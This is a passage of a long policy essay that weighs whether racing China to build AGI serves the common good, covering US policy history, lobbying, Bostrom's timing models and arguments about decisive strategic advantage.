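# Does Racing Other Nations to Build AI First Serve the Common Good?

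## The argument from competition and what it must prove

Governments and companies that want to build AI quickly often point to a rival. They argue that if one country holds back, another will take the lead, and the result will be worse than if the first had pressed on. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the plan's introduction (annotated by the Center for a New American Security in *Noteworthy*, 2025), the administration predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies, and promises to dismantle regulations it considers unnecessary.

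President Trump gave a shorter version of the argument in September 2026. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about slowing down, he said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Whether that is a good reason to go faster depends on what winning brings, who receives it, and what is lost by going faster.

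### The technology and the standard

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The race is usually about what comes after them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect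 AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and compute, so controlling compute is one of the main ways a government can influence the pace of AI development. A government can help companies build more compute at home, and it can restrict a rival's supply through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making machines abroad. AI systems also increasingly help to write the software behind their successors. If that help compounds, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, so some people think even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

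The common good here means outcomes for everyone affected, including people in the rival country and in countries outside the contest. It has three tests: whether the world avoids catastrophe, whether the benefits reach people widely, and whether those who hold power over AI remain answerable for how they use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic when it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An outcome can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a single dominant country might prevent a war over AI and share its medicines generously, but still answer to nobody outside its borders.

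### Four premises

To show that racing serves the common good, someone making the competition argument has to establish four things:

1. The rival will build the technology anyway, whatever one's own country does.
2. A rival's lead would be worse for the world than one's own.
3. Moving faster changes who leads.
4. The gain from leading exceeds what the extra speed costs.

The premise that the rival will build advanced AI anyway assumes that its plans don't depend on what America does. China may well be building advanced AI, but its pace might depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side most prefers to race alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and least prefers to hold back alone. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but both like the result less than mutual restraint. Dung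 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because they think a country can influence whether its opponent races. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and suggest that talk of a race may create one, since each side reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent.

People who claim that a rival's lead would be worse usually fear that an authoritarian government would use AI to entrench its control at home and extend it abroad. The most dramatic form of the claim assumes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the race can be won in this way. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but only at the margin, as in other globally competitive industries, and they conclude that regulators should weigh AI's costs and benefits as they do for drugs or cars. One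 can hold either view and believe that a Chinese lead would be worse, but the two views differ on how much worse, and that difference matters a lot. A rival's lead would also have to be worse for the world as a whole. Americans' preference for an American lead is little evidence of what people in Jakarta or Lagos should hope for.

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could erase an American lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The warning holds only if rules would slow American developers by a large part of that lead while Chinese developers keep their pace. Arbel and Tokson think the leader's discoveries leak so readily that speeding up the leader can also speed up the follower.

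The remaining question is whether speed is worth its risks. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, stated the premise in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Hegseth is comparing two risks, and a defender of racing has arguments about both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present the case for it fairly. Alignment researchers may need powerful models to study, and such models may themselves do some of the research, so slower development could delay progress on alignment as well as the danger. They reply that a racer gives up some caution in testing and deployment, and leaves society less time to adapt.

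### Claims that often run together

The case for racing in the national interest differs from the case for racing in everyone's interest. The Action Plan promises a golden age of flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". Governments normally make such promises, but the benefit is national. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly separate two versions of the argument. The self-interested version holds that a nation should race if racing is good for that nation, while the moral version also requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world. Allies notice the difference. In CNAS's commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri points to a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking other countries to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

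A country can also stay ahead without going faster. With a lead of eight months, it could spend two on safety testing and still be ahead by six. It could also protect its lead by guarding its models against theft. Trump's remark that he wants to keep America in front is a reason to care about the lead, but it is a reason to reject a particular rule only if that rule would use up all or a significant part of the lead.

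A country can widen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. The White House plan includes both, with less red tape at home and tighter enforcement of export controls on compute. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. But deregulation brings AGI sooner, while export controls delay it. Export controls may increase hostility, but they can widen the lead without shortening anyone's safety testing, so evidence that they work is not evidence for deregulation.

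### A break-even sum

A small formula shows how the premises fit together. It is an illustration, and so are the numbers in it. Let the value of the outcome to the world be

W = (1 − c) × [q × V_own + (1 − q) × V_rival]

where c is the chance of catastrophe and q is the chance that one's own side leads. V_own is how good the world turns out if one's own side leads and no catastrophe happens, and V_rival is the same for the rival. A catastrophe counts as zero. The tests about shared benefits and answerable power enter through the two values, and the test about catastrophe enters through c, which covers war as well as loss of control over AI.

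Suppose that V_own is 1, V_rival is 0.6, q is 0.7 and c is 5 per cent. The bracket is then 0.88 and W is 0.836. If moving faster raises q to 0.8, the bracket rises to 0.92, and W stays above 0.836 only while c is below about 9.1 per cent. So the country can add up to about 4.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk before the extra speed makes the world worse off. If moving faster raises q only to 0.72, that limit drops to about 0.9 percentage points.

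The most extra risk worth taking is roughly the gain in the chance of leading multiplied by the difference that leading makes. The table varies these two factors and keeps everything else as before.

| Situation | Gain in q | V_rival | Limit on added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed helps a good deal | 10 points | 0.6 | 4.1 points |
| Speed helps a little | 2 points | 0.6 | 0.9 points |
| The two leaders would be nearly as good | 10 points | 0.9 | 1.0 point |
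| The rival's lead is as bad as catastrophe | 10 points | 0 | 11.9 points |
| The rival matches the speed | none | any | none |

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be ruinous can therefore accept nearly three times as much risk as in the base case. The same calculation shows how national and common interests can diverge. If Americans value a Chinese lead at only 0.2 for themselves, but it is worth 0.6 to the world, acceleration that adds 7 points of risk would seem worthwhile to Americans, whose limit is about 9 points, even though it would be bad for the world.

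When the rival speeds up to match, q does not rise, and any added risk is a loss unless the benefits of earlier arrival outweigh it. A supporter of racing will object that the rival was going to speed up regardless. If so, racing should be compared with falling behind. If standing still would let q slip from 0.7 to 0.6, keeping up is worth about 4.3 points of added risk, again starting from 5 per cent. But if the rival speeds up only in response, both sides take on added risk and neither gains a lead.

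The formula also has the same level of danger whoever leads. If the rival would be more careless, a lower V_rival can account for that. Raising the chance of catastrophe under the rival's lead from 5 to 15 per cent reduces V_rival from 0.6 to about 0.54, which raises the limit in the base case from 4.1 points to about 4.8.

The section "What being first is supposed to secure" gives evidence on the gap between the two values. "Whether China is racing to build AGI" and "When rivals can slow down together" cover how far the rival's pace depends on one's own, and "Whether moving faster widens the lead" covers how much speed changes q. "Why racers spend less on safety" and "How a race affects the risk of war" cover c. The two sections on past national races look at how similar judgements turned out.

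### What earlier arrival is worth

The formula contains no dates. If advanced AI can cure diseases, delay means that people die who could have been saved, so speed has some value even when no one gains on a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to work out how much value in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal.

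His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and counts only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

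Racing, however, is a choice between launching sooner and launching later, so a second model fits it better. In this model, one in 40 people die each year until launch, while safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is better as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months. The best delay rises to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and falls to zero if it is 5 per cent.

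Bostrom's equations can also be used to calculate, for the worked example, how much added risk is offset by getting superintelligence a year earlier. With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the answer is about 2.3 percentage points, or about 0.7 if superintelligence brings only 20 extra years of life. So even a race that leaves q unchanged could benefit people now alive, provided that it brought the technology forward by a year and added less risk than that. This is a serious argument for speed, and critics of racing have to answer it.

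The value of AI arriving earlier depends on its benefits being widely shared and hardly at all on which country builds it first, so it is not a reason to beat China. If a cure for cancer crosses borders, a patient in Ohio gains as much from one developed in Shanghai in 2030 as from one developed in San Francisco that year. Bostrom does not address how the gains would be divided between the leading country and the rest.

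The result also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom counts only existing people, and he notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Counting future generations need not rule out every gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks, which is worrying because such actors may be making the decision.

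Adding up life-years also has odd consequences. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of humanity, with very long lives for the survivors. Few people would call the second an acceptable policy. Bostrom's later models address some of these worries. For example, discounting future years by 3 per cent annually lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, though the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the existing-people view as the whole truth, and that it could be part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing,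 which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom summarizes his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, he recommends pausing at that stage for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a frontrunner takes it alone, using up its lead on extra precautions. But that pause ends when a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts the current lead, whoever holds it, at a few months. A close race could therefore bring AGI early, as he wants, without the pause that makes early arrival safer.

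## How the argument has been used to shape policy

In many government decisions on bills, budgets and export licences, somebody has warned about a rival nation, though governments have rarely had to choose outright between launching superintelligence now and launching it later. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how, in the United States, technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu's article on the same research, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, follows the argument through newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress and companies' submissions to government.

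The Biden and Trump administrations both used the race argument, but to support different policies. Under President Biden, the influential voices included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Anthropic, and think tanks worried about catastrophic risk, and the policy was to keep advanced chips from China. Under President Trump, they have been investors such as David Sacks, and the policy has been to remove rules at home and sell American technology abroad. Knowing who wanted which policies and who had access to officials doesn't establish what the government would have done without the argument, and most of these policies also had supporters with other reasons.

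### From China's plan to American chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described the AI contest as at least as consequential as the space race. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials the same year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

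Mark Zuckerberg made the argument to the Senate in April 2018, after senators summoned him because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that faced different rules. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the notes in its account of the supposed race. Facebook was not broken up, and in 2023 the institute still called the United States a global outlier for its lack of federal privacy protections. Zuckerberg's argument can't fully explain these outcomes, since Congress fails to pass most bills for reasons unrelated to China.

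The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, made a much broader case in 2021, warning that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies that had pressed for the money also did well. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and in 2022 Scale won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million.

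The commission got more of what it wanted on chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift from restricting particular firms to restricting the compute behind frontier AI. The government added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, was one of several officials whose work led to the controls.

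### Safety bills and the Action Plan

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the argument shifted to rules for AI itself. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings, finds that industry witnesses linked unfettered development to American values, and that several senators then did the same. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building the Communist Party's values into its AI, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens open societies. His worry is a reason to care who leads, but it could justify more rules for American developers as easily as fewer.

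California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to lobby their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models without regard to how people would use them, so it is unclear whether the warning about China contributed to the veto. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

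Two months after the veto, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as evidence that the idea of a race had taken hold in Washington. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to build the atomic bomb. In contrast, the Action Plan that the White House published eight months after the recommendation leaves AI development mostly to private companies and tries to remove obstacles for them.

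Those companies had told the administration which obstacles they meant. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the day Trump revoked the order, and Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to do so. In March, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every request, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. In the finished plan, the administration promised to speed up permits and government purchases of AI, and to discourage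 state regulation.

### The attempts to block state laws

Congress has been slow to regulate AI, so states have written many of the rules, and companies complain that these differ from state to state. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

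In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by the law professor Gilad Abiri. Senators cut the ban to five years and then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban, blames its defeat on bad drafting and procedural trouble, so the senators may not have rejected the competition argument. In November Trump asked Congress to try again, either in the annual defence bill or in a separate one. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American competitiveness, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, soon said that the defence bill "wasn't the best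 place" for the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treats his remark as a defeat for a powerful coalition of companies.

The White House then acted alone. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) describes a planned order under which the Commerce Department would restrict states' access to some rural broadband money, depending on their AI laws. That December, Trump issued an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to enact a national framework by the end of the year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft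 that followed in June. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was still unlikely to act before the midterm elections.

After sixteen months, supporters of a ban had gone from asking for ten years to asking for three, and they still had no statute. The argument was also used in the Colorado case, though it is hard to see how a state law against discrimination would change which country reaches AGI first. Supporters can reply that a burden that is trivial in one state could matter when fifty states each have their own rules. But to justify blocking every state law for years, they would need at least a rough estimate of the total burden.

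### The executive order of May 2026

In May 2026 the argument delayed a federal safety measure by twelve days. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and had limited access to it for fear that hackers would use it. The White House drafted an executive order in response. Most of the draft directed federal agencies to strengthen their own defences. It also set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

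The White House cancelled the signing of the AI executive order on 21 May, about three hours before it was due, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow the release of American models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build such models, made similar calls. There may have been other reasons. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that several chief executives could not attend.

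On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on government review of AI models, without a ceremony. The text was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). One change that mattered to the companies gave the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90 (the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). OpenAI and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, both welcomed the order, though Warner added that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

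Sacks worried about a 90-day delay. By his own later estimate, America led by six to nine months, so delaying every American release by 90 days would use up a third to a half of the lead. But the review would have delayed only a model's release. While officials tested the model, the company could have used it in its own research and kept training the next one. Companies could also have declined to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the delay was a drawback, and that government testers might not have kept up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They still think the cyber threat justified the scheme. They add that without an order, officials would get access through back channels on unwritten terms. This was already happening. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

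### What countries give up for speed

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning behind such decisions, which holds that each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He says this reasoning assumes that a lead won through deregulation will last, that rules slow developers substantially, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

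He rejects all three. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. His evidence on the effects of regulation comes mainly from research on environmental rules, where reviews find that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that good rules can prompt innovation. On security, he argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, helps more groups work towards biological weapons in the medium term, and leaves AGI without effective human control in the long term. If every country follows the racing argument, each discards its safeguards to beat the others and all end up more exposed. He calls this result "mutually assured deregulation".

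Abiri's definition makes the argument he criticizes easier to refute. Someone can oppose a particular rule because they think it does more harm than good, without believing that speed matters more than *any* reduction in risk. The evidence from environmental regulation also applies imperfectly to AI. A car maker delayed three months by an emissions rule loses some sales, but the same delay in AI could matter a great deal if progress compounds. Still, the second assumption he identifies is often the argument's weak point in practice, because people who invoke China against a rule tend to take the delay for granted when they most need to show it.

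The AI Now Institute examines what the public loses when the argument is used in debates over antitrust, privacy and state support for industry. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper claiming that a set of antitrust bills would threaten national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. A year later the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" in opposing a federal privacy bill. AI Now replies that China has been tightening its data protection law and has penalised its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. American lobbyists were therefore wrong to describe their rivals as unregulated, though AI Now doesn't claim that China enforces its privacy rules well.

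The institute's third concern is public money. Rivalry has helped persuade both parties to subsidise AI and chips, but the government has attached few conditions that would make it less dependent on the largest companies. For example, a planned national computing resource for academic researchers would probably have to rent its infrastructure from those companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms-race story now brings American AI firms the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) similarly complains that Google's interests are increasingly merged with those of the American state.

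Antitrust and privacy law have little to do with preventing catastrophe. They affect how widely the benefits of AI are shared and whether those who control it remain answerable, so weakening them lowers V_own, the value of winning in the break-even sum. In the worked example, raising the chance of leading from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the value of the outcome, before accounting for catastrophe, from 0.88 to 0.92. If the measures used to do this also cut V_own from 1 to 0.95, the value falls back to 0.88. A country can therefore lose by racing even if racing improves its chance of leading and adds no danger.

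Looser copyright limits would save AI developers money at the expense of writers and artists. The administration's March 2026 framework covers both AI training and liability, and the law firm Proskauer reports that officials think such measures are necessary to keep America's lead. Permits for data centres allow construction that burdens people living nearby. The environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch argues in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that talk of a race gives companies free rein to build facilities that use vast amounts of water and energy.

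The competition argument is stronger for speeding up permits than for most of its other uses. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the policy group Silverado, told a congressional hearing that compute is the most important input to winning, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. If he is right, delaying a large data centre by a year could directly affect the lead, while breaking up a social media company probably would not. The argument doesn't settle who should pay for the water and power, since a government can approve a site quickly and still make the developer pay for them.

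### One premise, opposite policies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports. He has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and in a 2024 essay he proposed that democracies scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The chip maker Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks agrees that sales can help, because he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China.

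American policymakers who invoke the race all want to beat China, but they disagree about what winning means. If AGI is close and whoever builds it first gains lasting dominance, it makes sense to deny China compute even if American companies lose sales. If AI is more like other industries, market share matters more. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", which fits the policy of selling abroad. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that poorly communicated export controls have pushed other countries towards local suppliers. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift towards selling abroad to American technology companies, which had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and began to look for foreign customers.

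The argument has been used both for and against domestic regulation. Zuckerberg thought that breaking up American companies would help China, while Biden held in his 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is another country setting the global standard, yet he reportedly wanted Trump to sign the May order. The essay *Regulate or Compete?* uses the American lead as a reason to regulate, because a country that is well ahead can adopt guardrails even if they slow it down.

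### China, the European Union and Britain

Abiri finds that the competitive case against regulation is made in China as well as in the United States. But Beijing has also regulated because it wants to lead in technology. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI. American rhetoric also affects the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that each country's talk of racing can weaken the advocates of caution in the other.

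In Europe, the fear is of falling behind America as well as China. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 commits the EU to becoming a global leader in AI and stresses competitiveness. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "simplification" before openly advocating deregulation that October, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. The paper examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. Because the count reflects how often journalists described such influence, it doesn't measure how much the influence changed the law.

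Some people in Britain have drawn the opposite conclusion from their country's weaker position. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025), which summarises a discussion that included people from government and defence, accepts that Britain cannot outcompete China in AI. It warns against describing the relationship as an arms race and suggests looking for shared interests with China on AI safety. A country with no realistic chance of coming first has less to gain from racing, and it shares the risk if others race carelessly.

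### The charge of self-interest

The people who warn most forcefully about China often stand to gain from the policies they recommend. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China gain superiority. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen. Most of them represented corporate interests. The count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles.

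The argument may still be true even if companies profit from it, and many of its advocates are sincere. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on chip controls, and he had no obvious commercial reason to want them. The companies' interests also differ. Nvidia loses sales under the controls that Anthropic supports, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the review scheme that Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against.

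Critics of racing also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. The same foundation funded two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip policy, so its money has supported both the makers of race-based policy and one of that policy's sharpest critics. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* expresses distrust of safety philanthropy too, arguing that philanthropic interest in existential risk brought government closer to the industry, mostly through voluntary schemes that companies led.

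Supporters of racing make a similar charge. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk at which Xue Lan, a professor who advises the Chinese government, called the race "an inaccurate narrative". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, objected that two of the four panellists were affiliated with that government. Xue has a reason to play down the race, but he could still be right, just as Zuckerberg could be right about the drawbacks of consent rules.

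A speaker's motives matter most when nobody else can check the claim. When Altman warned officials in 2017 about a secret Chinese project, he wanted billions from them, so they had good reason to want independent evidence before trusting him. Motives matter less for a claim about how long a safety review delays a release, because it is much easier to test.

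## What being first is supposed to secure

The value of a lead in AI is much harder to test than the length of a safety review, because nobody has yet held a long lead in very powerful AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a leader must be ahead on, by how much and for how long. Advocates of racing argue that a lead might let its holder dominate everyone else permanently, decide how the world governs AI, or have time to be careful. These benefits require leads of different sizes and would affect people elsewhere very differently.

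### Dominance over rivals

The most ambitious claim is that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. The reasoning is that AGI could do most work, including research, so a country with many such systems would pull ahead economically and technologically, and then militarily.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people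 and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

He expects this to hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

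In the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) contrasts the AI race with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, America could have caught up by building its own faster. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because its rival will keep using its better AI to build even better AI.

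But self-improvement doesn't by itself lengthen a lead, measured in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability on some scale doubles every six months. The leader is always twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose that AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month. After six months, the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower, but the follower is still six months behind. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use its greater capability to stop the follower, or progress faster than the follower will at the same stage, perhaps because it has more compute.

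Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might well dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but they doubt that it would dominate a rival slightly behind. If AI rises through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, even though no country could overpower a rival just one level below it. They also see obstacles to getting that far ahead. Extra compute and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than pushing forward. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or it can steal the stronger model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would withstand the most capable states, they put AI companies at about two or three. A rival that feared domination might also try sabotage or even a military attack.

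I find their point about control more important than any of these.

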